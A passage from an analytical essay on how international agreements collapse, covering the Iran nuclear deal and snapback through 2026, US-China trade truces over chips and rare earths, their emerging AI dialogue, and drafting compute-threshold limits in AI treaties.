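The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checked only Iran's side of the agreement. It counted centrifuges, measured stocks and watched sites through cameras. Iran's past conduct is much of the reason only its side was inspected. It had secretly built an enrichment plant at Natanz, which opponents of the government exposed in 2002, and later began another at Fordow. It had also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, so it already owed the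 IAEA access to its nuclear material. The American duties were different in kind, since anyone could find out whether a president had signed a sanctions waiver.

The United States could sign every sanctions waiver and still frighten banks away from Iran. It had also promised not to undermine the return of normal trade, but no inspectorate measured whether trade returned. In July 2017 the White House said that Trump had urged other leaders at a summit to stop doing business with Iran, and Iran's foreign minister called this a violation. Iran could complain to a joint commission of the deal's participants, as it did when Congress renewed a sanctions law in December 2016, but the commission had no independent reports on American conduct. By contrast, the IAEA published figures on Iran every quarter, so even if Iran exceeded the deal's limits slightly, the excess entered an official record.

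### A certificate about something else

Congress had added its own test in the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which Obama signed in May 2015. The Act required the president to tell Congress every 90 days whether he could certify four conditions. Three concerned Iran's conduct, requiring that Iran was fully implementing the deal, had not committed a material breach that it had failed to cure, and had not taken action that could significantly advance a weapons programme. The fourth concerned American interests, requiring the president to find that suspending sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done and vital to national security. If he did not certify all four, Congress could restore sanctions through a fast procedure that began with a 60-day window.

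Trump issued the certification in April and July 2017 but refused on 13 October. His formal ground was proportionality, and the law allowed him to refuse on that ground even if Iran was keeping every limit. The deal itself did not require certification, so the refusal broke no promise to Iran, and the sanctions stayed suspended.

But in his speech that day, Trump also accused Iran of "multiple violations". He said it had twice exceeded the limit of 130 tonnes on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and had intimidated inspectors. The IAEA had recorded both heavy-water excesses in 2016, each of less than one tonne, and Iran had corrected them. The deal's text gave 130 tonnes as an estimate of Iran's needs, so it was open to dispute whether a small excess was a violation. Yukiya Amano, who led the IAEA, responded that day by saying Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments.

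The inspection record could not have settled the argument, because Trump's main complaints were about the deal's terms. He objected that its limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. He had called it a terrible deal during his election campaign, before inspectors had spent a year checking it. His administration openly changed policy, but justified the change partly by accusing Iran of violations. A state that reverses its policy can therefore accuse its partner of breach, as well as face that charge itself.

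Congress did not restore the sanctions within its 60 days. On 8 May 2018 Trump withdrew from the deal and ordered all the suspended American sanctions restored, giving companies 90 or 180 days to wind up their business with Iran. He cited documents about Iran's past work on a nuclear weapon, which Israel had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. The next day Amano said that Iran was still implementing its commitments. Britain, France and Germany regretted the decision and said they would stay in the deal.

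The Israeli documents deserve more weight than the heavy water because they strengthened the case that Iran had concealed its history. They did not show that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits, and much of the weapons work they described had ended in 2003. In 2019 the IAEA found traces of processed uranium at a site in Tehran that Iran had never declared. Iran could therefore have kept within the 2015 limits and still broken its separate safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which required it to declare old nuclear material. A suspicious American official had good reason to think it more likely that Iran was hiding something, although the quarterly enrichment figures remained sound.

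### Iran's reduced performance

Iran stayed within the main limits for another year while the Europeans tried to maintain trade with it. They had little success, because few large companies would risk losing access to the American market. In May 2019 Iran announced that it would gradually stop observing the deal, in steps about 60 days apart, and would reverse those steps if it received the promised economic benefits.

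Iran passed the limit on its stock of enriched uranium at the start of July 2019 and the 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment a week later. In September it dropped the restrictions on centrifuge research, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. In January 2020 it said it would no longer accept any limit on the number of its centrifuges. Iran announced each step in public, and IAEA inspectors confirmed what it had done.

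Iran said the deal permitted this, citing paragraphs 26 and 36. Paragraph 26 records Iran's statement that it would treat the return of sanctions "as grounds to cease performing its commitments" in whole or in part. Paragraph 36 lets a participant stop performing if its complaint has not been resolved to its satisfaction after going through the joint commission and, if necessary, foreign ministers or an advisory board. Britain, France and Germany rejected Iran's argument in January 2020. They said Iran had never properly started the paragraph 36 procedure, and they started it themselves against Iran. Iran replied that it had begun the process in 2018 by writing to the other participants.

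Paragraph 26 gave Iran the better case, because it specifically mentions the return of sanctions and sets no procedure. On that reading, Iran's early steps were a permitted response and not a breach. However, the paragraph only records what Iran had said it would do, and the other participants did not say that they agreed. Iran's position also weakened as it went further, because it could ship out surplus uranium but could not reverse what its engineers had learned about advanced centrifuges.

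Iran's domestic politics then made the steps harder to reverse. In December 2020, after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, parliament passed a law that ordered the government to enrich uranium to 20 per cent and to restrict inspections unless sanctions relief came quickly. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that had given inspectors wider access. Iran had been applying it voluntarily, so the access depended on a policy that parliament could end. That April Iran began enriching to 60 per cent.

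Trump's successor, Joe Biden, wanted to return to the deal, and talks nearly succeeded in 2022. Iran asked for a guarantee that a later president would not leave again. American negotiators answered that no president could bind the next one to a political commitment. They were right about the law, so Iran had to consider how far it could rely on a second American promise.

### How snapback worked

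The negotiators had worried in 2015 that Iran might cheat and that Russia or China would then use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect it. Their solution, called snapback, was part of the Council's resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal. It reversed the usual effect of a veto:

1. A participant takes its complaint through the deal's dispute procedure, which lasts about 35 days unless the parties extend it.
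2. If the complaint remains unresolved, the participant notifies the Security Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance".
3. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that would continue the relief from sanctions.
4. Any permanent member can veto that resolution, including the one that complained.
5. If the Council adopts no such resolution in time, all the earlier UN sanctions return automatically.

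The complaining state did not have to prove its charge. The Council had to consider the views of the states involved, but a permanent member could force the sanctions back even if the other fourteen members thought Iran innocent. Iran could also notify the Council of American non-performance, but the only automatic result would have been sanctions on Iran. Iran's practical remedy was to stop meeting its own commitments, which gave the other parties grounds for snapback.

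The United States tried to use the mechanism in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo argued that resolution 2231 still listed the United States as a participant and that nobody had amended the list. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, including Britain, France and Germany, and the Council's president took no action. Pompeo declared in September that UN sanctions had returned, but almost every other government refused to apply them because it thought the United States had forfeited its right to complain. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

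In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, largely over undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed three nuclear sites. Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. Britain, France and Germany had until 18 October to use snapback, when it was due to expire. They notified the Council on 28 August and offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran restored access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

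On 19 September the Council failed to adopt a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. A later Russian and Chinese proposal for more time also failed, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Iran had agreed earlier that month to resume inspections, including at the bombed sites, but TRT World's *Iran says it will halt cooperation with IAEA* reports that Iran's top security council warned that cooperation would "effectively be suspended" if the sanctions came back. By carrying out their threat to restore the sanctions, the Europeans used up their last means of pressing Iran to admit inspectors and gave it a reason to refuse.

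Russia and China say the sanctions never returned. In the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*, Russia's representative argues that Britain, France and Germany lost the right to use the mechanism through their own "chronic violations" of the deal, and China's representative blames the American withdrawal for the whole crisis. The Europeans had kept some sanctions in October 2023 that the deal required them to lift. They cited Iran's earlier failure to meet its own commitments, which Iran justified by the American withdrawal. Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal and had started the dispute procedure in 2020, so their right to complain was much stronger than Pompeo's, though no court has ruled on it.

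### Iran in late 2026

The disagreement has since spread to the bodies meant to monitor the sanctions. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of an independent panel of experts (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Iran, like Russia and China, maintains that resolution 2231 expired in October 2025. In a letter of 2 December, Iran told the UN Secretary-General that he no longer had a mandate to report on the resolution (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*).

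Iran's duty to admit inspectors comes from its safeguards agreement, a binding treaty that long predates the deal, so the duty does not depend on that argument. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for failing to comply with its safeguards agreement. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any new measure.

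IAEA inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025, and in the latest quarter they visited only the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr. They cannot account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The four countries cited Grossi's repeated statements that no technical obstacle prevents access.

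Iran blames the attacks for the lost monitoring. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA it could not discuss monitoring while the American president threatened to bomb its nuclear sites again. The threat was credible because the United States and Israel had struck Iran again from 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader. Iran also complained of an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the IAEA to protect what the agency learned. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, quotes Iran's ambassador as saying that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect.

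Iran's refusal is weaker evidence of a hidden weapons effort than it would have been in 2017, because even an Iran with nothing to hide would now have strong reasons to keep the location of its uranium from governments that might bomb it. Since a refusal is now likely whether or not Iran is honest, it should change an observer's estimate only a little. But the possible harm is very large, and Iran has not accepted even the gradual measures that the IAEA suggested in November. The agency says it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted no nuclear material, but it has not found that Iran has diverted any.

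Talks between Washington and Tehran have stalled. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said on 1 December that he did not expect them to resume soon but thought a deal was still achievable before Trump's term ends, according to TASS's *UN chief says Iran deal still achievable before Trump term ends*.

### Comparing the two collapses

| | Plutonium agreement | Iran deal |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of agreement | Treaty that both countries applied provisionally, with its entry into force in dispute | Political commitment, which a UN resolution endorsed |
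| The American reversal | Proposed a new disposal method in 2016 and cancelled the fuel plant in 2018 | Restored sanctions in 2018 |
| What inspectors checked | No disposal of the 34 tonnes, since neither country had begun it | Iran's enrichment, stocks and sites, but not sanctions relief |
| Who judged compliance | Each government for itself | The American president, then Iran, then Britain, France and Germany |
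| What the records settled | The United States wanted a new method and had not obtained Russia's consent | Iran kept the main limits until mid-2019 and then exceeded them openly |
| What they left open | Whether dilution was good enough | Whether Iran could lawfully reduce its performance, and whether UN sanctions returned |

Good records did not prevent a charge of breach in either case. American budget documents had set out the plutonium plan, its cost and its motive in detail, which makes a charge of concealment hard to sustain, but Russia's complaint was that it had not consented. In Iran's case, the IAEA produced about as thorough a record as any arms control agreement has had. That record made it harder for Trump to persuade other governments. None of the remaining participants followed him out of the deal, and most of the Security Council rejected Pompeo's claim two years later.

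The American reversal was probably more a pretext for Russia's suspension of the plutonium agreement than its cause. Relations had broken down over Ukraine since 2014, Russia had already ended other nuclear cooperation, and it abandoned two more nuclear agreements within days of suspending this one. It might well have done so even if the MOX plant had been on schedule. But Washington had announced a new method before obtaining written consent, so Russia could cite a real clause when it complained.

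The American reversal did much more damage to the Iran deal. Iran exceeded the main limits only after the sanctions returned, and its first steps followed the sequence it had described in 2015. The deal might still have failed later, because its limits were temporary, many Republicans and Israel's government opposed it, and Iran had concealed nuclear work before. The American exit also did not force Iran to enrich uranium to 60 per cent or make Israel attack in 2025. Those decisions came years later, when the participants could still have revived the deal and nearly did.

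One way to tell a grievance from a pretext is to ask whether the accuser's demands would repair the alleged breach. Meeting Russia's 2016 conditions would not have produced any reactor fuel. American demands after the 2018 withdrawal covered missiles, prisoners and Iranian forces in Syria, and Iran could have observed every limit in the deal without meeting them. Iran's 2019 demand closely matched its complaint, since it asked for the economic benefits that the sanctions had taken away. The European offer of August 2025 mostly matched too, because two of its three conditions were access for inspectors and an account of the uranium. A government with a sound complaint may still add unrelated demands to improve its bargaining position, as Russia did, so a mismatch does not prove that the complaint is false. But when the demands do not match the complaint, the accused government may correct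 the alleged breach and still not bring its partner back.

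## US-China disputes over chips and AI, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, the United States and China quarrelled over chips and rare earths, and within three weeks of publishing their trade truce, each had accused the other of breaking it. The truce was about a page long, so they had much less text to cite than the governments that fell out over the plutonium agreement and the Iran deal, which were both long documents.

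### Three weeks in May 2025

In April 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China retaliated. On 4 April it also began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in cars, missiles and many other machines. China dominates the supply, so factories abroad soon ran short.

Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated a truce in Geneva, and both governments published it on 12 May. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025) commits them to act by 14 May. Each would suspend 24 percentage points of its new tariffs for 90 days, keep 10 points and cancel the later increases. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The two sides would then set up a mechanism for further talks.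 Geopolitechs' *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* gives the Chinese and English versions, and neither has a clause about chips or software.

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Its first announcement said that using them "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025). BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned only that using the chips "risks violating" the controls.

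BIS based its argument on an existing rule, General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to deal in goods they know were made or moved in violation of the export controls. BIS thought that Huawei had probably developed or produced its chips in violation of the controls, so a Chinese company that used them in China might be breaking American law. The softer wording made little practical difference. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* concludes that the guidance amounted to a ban on using, selling, financing or servicing three Ascend models, for foreigners as well as Americans. But because BIS had only applied an old rule to new chips, American officials could say that the law had not changed, much as the Reagan administration reinterpreted the ABM Treaty without changing its text.

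Both sides cut their tariffs on 14 May. China also suspended its restrictions on several dozen American companies for 90 days, but it still required licences for rare-earth exports. By 16 May it was calling the Huawei guidance "unilateral bullying", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025). On 19 May its commerce ministry said that the guidance undermined the Geneva consensus and that the new wording had not fixed this.

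From 23 May, the Commerce Department sent letters telling the leading makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. Engineers cannot lay out a modern chip without this software. On 28 May, the State Department announced that it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students. Meanwhile, Chinese officials were granting rare-earth licences slowly, and China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier.

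On 30 May Trump wrote that China had "totally violated" its agreement with the United States. Greer, the US Trade Representative, explained that critical minerals were not flowing as Washington had expected. The Chinese commerce ministry replied on 2 June that China had strictly carried out the agreement and that the United States had seriously undermined it. The ministry cited the Huawei guidance, the software letters and the student visas as evidence.

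### What the Geneva text covered

| Disputed act | Did the joint statement cover it? |
|---|---|
| American warning against Huawei's chips | No |
| American licence letters for chip-design software | No |
| American revocation of student visas | No |
| China's decision to keep licensing rare earths | Only if licensing was a countermeasure against the United States |
| China's slow approval of licences | Only on the same condition, and the text set no speed |

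The American charge had some basis in the text. China announced the rare-earth licences on the same day as its retaliatory tariffs, two days after the starting date in the truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025), a fact sheet from the day of the truce, described the deal as one to "eliminate retaliation". China could answer that the licences applied to exports to every country and protected its national security. European carmakers also ran short of rare earths, so the measure was not obviously "against the United States". But the date makes it hard to believe that retaliation played no part. Trump still exaggerated when he wrote "totally", because China had cut its tariffs on time.

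The ministry could also have been unable to approve applications faster, because it was running a new system and had received a flood of them. The number of licences was consistent with either explanation, but the deal that followed is better evidence. After talks in London on 9 and 10 June, China agreed to approve applications that met its rules, and the United States agreed to lift some of its restrictions. On 2 July the Commerce Department withdrew the software letters. Since China traded faster approvals for American concessions, it had probably been delaying at least some approvals deliberately.

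The text of the Geneva agreement gave China's complaint almost no support. The United States had promised only to change tariffs, and it did. China could point to the opening lines, where both governments promised to proceed in a spirit of "mutual opening" and "mutual respect", and the American warning against China's best AI chip one day later went against that spirit. But if Chinese negotiators believed they had secured a pause in American export controls, the agreement did not contain one. The American measures were open changes of policy that broke none of the promises the United States had made in Geneva.

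Both governments had older grievances. In a white paper published a month before the truce, China's State Council Information Office (2025) said that China had scrupulously honoured the "Phase One" trade agreement of 2020 and that the United States had not met its obligations. The first claim is doubtful. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute, an American research organisation, calculated that China bought only 58 per cent of the American exports it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021, though the pandemic disrupted trade in both years.

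### The same clause in autumn

In August 2025 the two governments renewed the truce for 90 days. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) refers to the Geneva commitments, and China again promised to suspend or remove its countermeasures. The United States again promised nothing about export controls, so the new text would not settle the May dispute if it recurred.

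The pattern repeated within weeks. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. The change reached thousands of subsidiaries, according to a Financial Times article (2025) published in Greek by Euro2day. On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls, under which a product made abroad could need a Chinese licence if it contained even a small amount of Chinese material. The next day Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November.

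None of these acts clearly broke the Stockholm text. The subsidiaries rule was an export control, so the American promises didn't cover it. China's new controls again applied to the whole world, though they came only ten days after the American rule. Even Trump's tariff, which would have wrecked the truce, might have been compatible with the wording, because the United States had agreed to suspend particular tariffs but had not promised to avoid new ones.

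Trump and Xi settled the matter in South Korea on 30 October, on terms their officials had worked out in Kuala Lumpur. Both sides suspended their recent export restrictions and new fees on each other's ships for a year. The United States also cut one set of tariffs by 10 percentage points, and China agreed to buy soybeans again. This time the governments identified the measures they were suspending and said for how long, so if the Commerce Department had enforced the subsidiaries rule in March 2026, nobody would have needed to argue about whether the rule was a countermeasure.

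### Nvidia's H20 and H200

The US changed its policy on selling chips to China several times in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to stay within earlier export limits. In April the government told the company it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped sales. In July the government reversed this, and by the end of the month Nvidia had restarted shipments, according to InfoCom's *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025). In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 per cent share for the government.

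These reversals were not breaches, because the United States had not promised China any chips, but they still affected trust. In eight months, Washington stopped, permitted, taxed and upgraded the supply of chips to Chinese companies, which gave them good reason to look for other suppliers.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator also summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a "backdoor", a hidden feature that could let outsiders track the chip or switch it off. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and China published no evidence of one. The question was still reasonable, because a bill before Congress would have required location checks in exported AI chips.

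This suspicion would complicate an AI agreement more than it complicated trade. Chips that reported their own location would make verification easier, but China has already treated that feature as a threat in American chips. A location device would have to satisfy American inspectors, and Chinese engineers would have to be able to examine it thoroughly or build it themselves.

By November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but Chinese companies were ordering few of them. Bessent attributed the low orders to China's effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Distrust of American hardware and policy could also explain them.

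### AI joins the trade talks

Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interprets Beijing's wider aim at the summit as extending the trade truce and heading off new American tariffs and export controls. If so, China had a reason to want AI talks regardless of its views on AI safety.

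The trade negotiators took charge of the AI talks. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai thought this was practical because the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable channel. They also expected the talks to lean towards export controls and the governance of models. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported from a commerce ministry briefing that He and Bessent led the first session in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations.

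On 8 September three US security agencies made a new complaint, accusing six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

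Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that during talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation by Chinese companies broke no promise between the two governments, because no agreement mentions it. The dispute is about contracts and trade secrets, and most of the evidence is in American companies' account records, which China cannot inspect.

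Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese list of results, with AI seventh. The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. Neither distillation nor chips is on the list. They also extended the trade truce, due to end on 10 November, by two months. Trump soon set limits on the new dialogue. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and he ruled out slowing American AI development.

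On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. The rule partly targeted data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

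The rule probably broke no promise, because the September list covers talks about AI and the Kuala Lumpur terms suspended a different rule. China could argue that the new rule hurts many of the same companies as the suspended one, since Chinese firms often rent foreign computing power through subsidiaries. That argument, like the one China made in June 2025, would be about the purpose of the truce.

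China reacted more mildly this time. In Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should manage disagreements they could not resolve immediately. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* interprets this as a veiled reference to the new curbs. It also reports that officials in Beijing blamed the curbs on divisions within the administration and saw Trump as the person most likely to restrain them. Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he later played them down. A government that attributes a hostile act to one faction has less reason to accuse its partner of cheating, and China also wanted the truce to last. Whether a government alleges a breach therefore depends partly on what it would lose by doing so.

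### The readouts side by side

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| September: next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| September: the alert channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| September: the name of the technology | The leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
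| November: human control | Humans always take part in military decisions that AI makes (Bessent, in an interview) | AI always remains under human control (Xi, in the official readout) |
| November: safety rules | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" (Trump, to journalists) | More communication and coordination on safety risks |

The American entries for September come from the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump seems to prefer "SI" to "AI" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. But many people use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, so an American official could one day argue that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account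 of Xi's view.

The difference over human control matters more. Bessent gave at least two versions of the pledge in one interview. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets for several hours, the general's order satisfies the second version, but the drones' choices violate the first.

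Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains neither version. Xi's sentence is broader than Bessent's in that it covers all AI, but it gives no rule for military decisions. A Chinese official could sincerely support human control and still deny having accepted the American wording. The pledge Biden and Xi made in 2024 was narrower, covering only nuclear weapons, but it did appear in a White House statement, which Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* quotes.

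The two governments also publish different accounts of ordinary calls. After Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to China's foreign minister on 11 November, the State Department reported that they had discussed denuclearisation and a possible meeting with Putin. China mentioned neither, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Each government chooses what to publicise, so China's silence about a military pledge does not prove that Xi refused one.

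### Did the November round take place?

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported on 21 November that both sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the delegations met.

It is unclear what would count as the promised round. The Korea Times wrote that "the next exchange" appeared to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading, both governments kept the promise on 19 November, whatever happened eight days later. United Daily News gives a third version of the deadline, in which the two sides had agreed to meet again within the fourth quarter. A December meeting would satisfy that version but neither official text.

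The incident channel is no clearer. Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries were setting up a direct line for prompt warnings about "serious" incidents but, according to VOA, did not say whether it was working yet. Neither September text contains the word "serious" or defines an incident.

### Where the next accusation could start

Attacks that use openly published models could easily cause a dispute about the alert channel. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after Shenzhen, Bessent blamed Chinese models for "any SI-based attack that you see". If criminals in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it to shut down American hospitals, Washington might ask why Beijing sent no warning. But the company that published the model would not know who had downloaded it, and the Chinese government might learn of the attack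 from the news. China might think it owed no alert for a crime others committed elsewhere, while American officials might accuse it of hiding how its technology had been used.

Distillation could cause the opposite complaint. An American company that found thousands of fake accounts being used to copy its model might ask Washington to report this through the channel as an AI incident. Chinese officials who consider distillation normal would probably see the report as a trade complaint and an abuse of a line meant for emergencies.

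Either government could accuse the other of breaking the military pledge. Frudd also reports that on 30 September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Under Bessent's broader version of the pledge, China could say that some of the command's future weapons break it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents, so the United States could make the same charge. Because the pledge has no written text, each government could apply the broad version to its rival and the narrow one to itself.

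Other terms exist only in speeches. Bessent, for example, said in a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he expected an exchange of testing practices. China did not include this exchange in the September list. Bessent stated only an expectation, but if no exchange happens, American officials may remember it as a promise. Trump's "joint guardrails" are even vaguer, because he did not explain what they were.

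The truce is due to end on 10 January 2027, according to Head Topics' *Xi Jinping and Donald Trump Meet in Shenzhen to Stabilize Trade Relations* (2026). Trump and Xi have one more chance to settle its future in person, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Each side already has a complaint about implementation. VOA reports that Washington is pressing China over farm purchases and critical minerals, and that Beijing will expand its farm purchases only alongside the agreed mutual tariff cuts.

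If the truce expires, neither government will have breached it, because its promises had an end date. But the AI dialogue is part of the same trade mechanism, and the same two men are in charge. China might cancel a session to protest against tariffs or chip controls, and American officials would have to decide whether China was protesting, changing its policy or avoiding questions about an incident. They might get no useful explanation, because they would also lose the meetings where they could ask for one.

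### Whether to keep the arrangement loose

The best argument for loose terms is that stricter ones are not available. Trump has said that he will not slow American AI or share its secrets. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). A negotiator who insisted on precise duties might lose the dialogue. Analysts told CBS News that the summit's new working groups mattered because they could stop disputes from escalating.

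The Geneva agreement offers some support for this view. Its loosest clause, which specified only who would continue the talks, turned out to be the most useful. Negotiators met in London a week after China's reply of 2 June and repaired most of the damage within a month. A loose arrangement also gives governments fewer promises to break. American AI policy changes so often that Washington would soon breach some of its duties if they were precise, perhaps without any dishonesty.

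In the earlier truce, China promised to remove "countermeasures" without listing them, and because the word was undefined, both governments could make accusations that sounded plausible at home. The truce of October 2025 named the suspended measures and lasted its full year, after which the two governments extended it. The precise terms may not be the only reason it lasted, since by then each government had learned how badly the other could hurt its industries. But they did remove one subject of dispute.

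Vague terms also do more harm to an alert system than to a dialogue. A dialogue that promises only an exchange of views can hardly fail if the two sides meet, but an alert system is useful only if each side can draw conclusions from the other's silence. Suppose American officials discover a serious AI accident in China that they were not alerted to, having previously put the chance that China would conceal such an accident at one in ten. If the two countries had clearly defined a reportable incident, an honest China might fail to send an alert only 10 per cent of the time, and the silence would raise the chance of concealment to about 53 per cent. If the definition were so vague that an honest China would stay silent half the time, the chance would rise only to about 18 per cent.

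The vague definition of an incident therefore protects a government from a charge of breach whether or not that government is honest. It also means more accidents go unreported, which defeats the purpose of the channel. Agreeing on what counts as an incident would reveal far less than reporting on training runs or admitting inspectors, so the usual objection about military secrets is weak here. But both governments would have to accept that some of their own accidents qualify.

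## Writing terms that survive a change of government

Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident is a drafting task, and better drafting could prevent several other disputes too. State A's reports stopped because they depended on an order that one person could revoke. The agreement could have specified which obligations A still had after the election, how A had to warn B, and what A had to do before it could leave.

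### Promises fixed to physical quantities

Negotiators can start by defining the promise without reference to domestic rules, so that a minister can't make it meaningless by raising a reporting threshold at home. If the agreement itself sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, a change to A's law doesn't change A's obligation to B.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and defined tonnage as the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel. No government could then justify a bigger ship by changing its own rules for weighing ships.

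A fixed number can become outdated, though. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after four years a run of 10^26 operations would achieve what had taken about 8 × 10^27 at the start. A could keep its promise exactly while B learned less each year about A's strongest models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, so A and B's agreement would not have covered them.

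States and companies can get around a numerical limit by staying just under it. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, and navies built many ships at or near the cap. If an agreement set a limit of 10^26 operations, an AI developer could stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deals with both problems by setting very low limits and making them easy to change. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. A technical body could revise these limits, subject to a veto by an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, because a limit on operations loses its effect if each operation achieves more.

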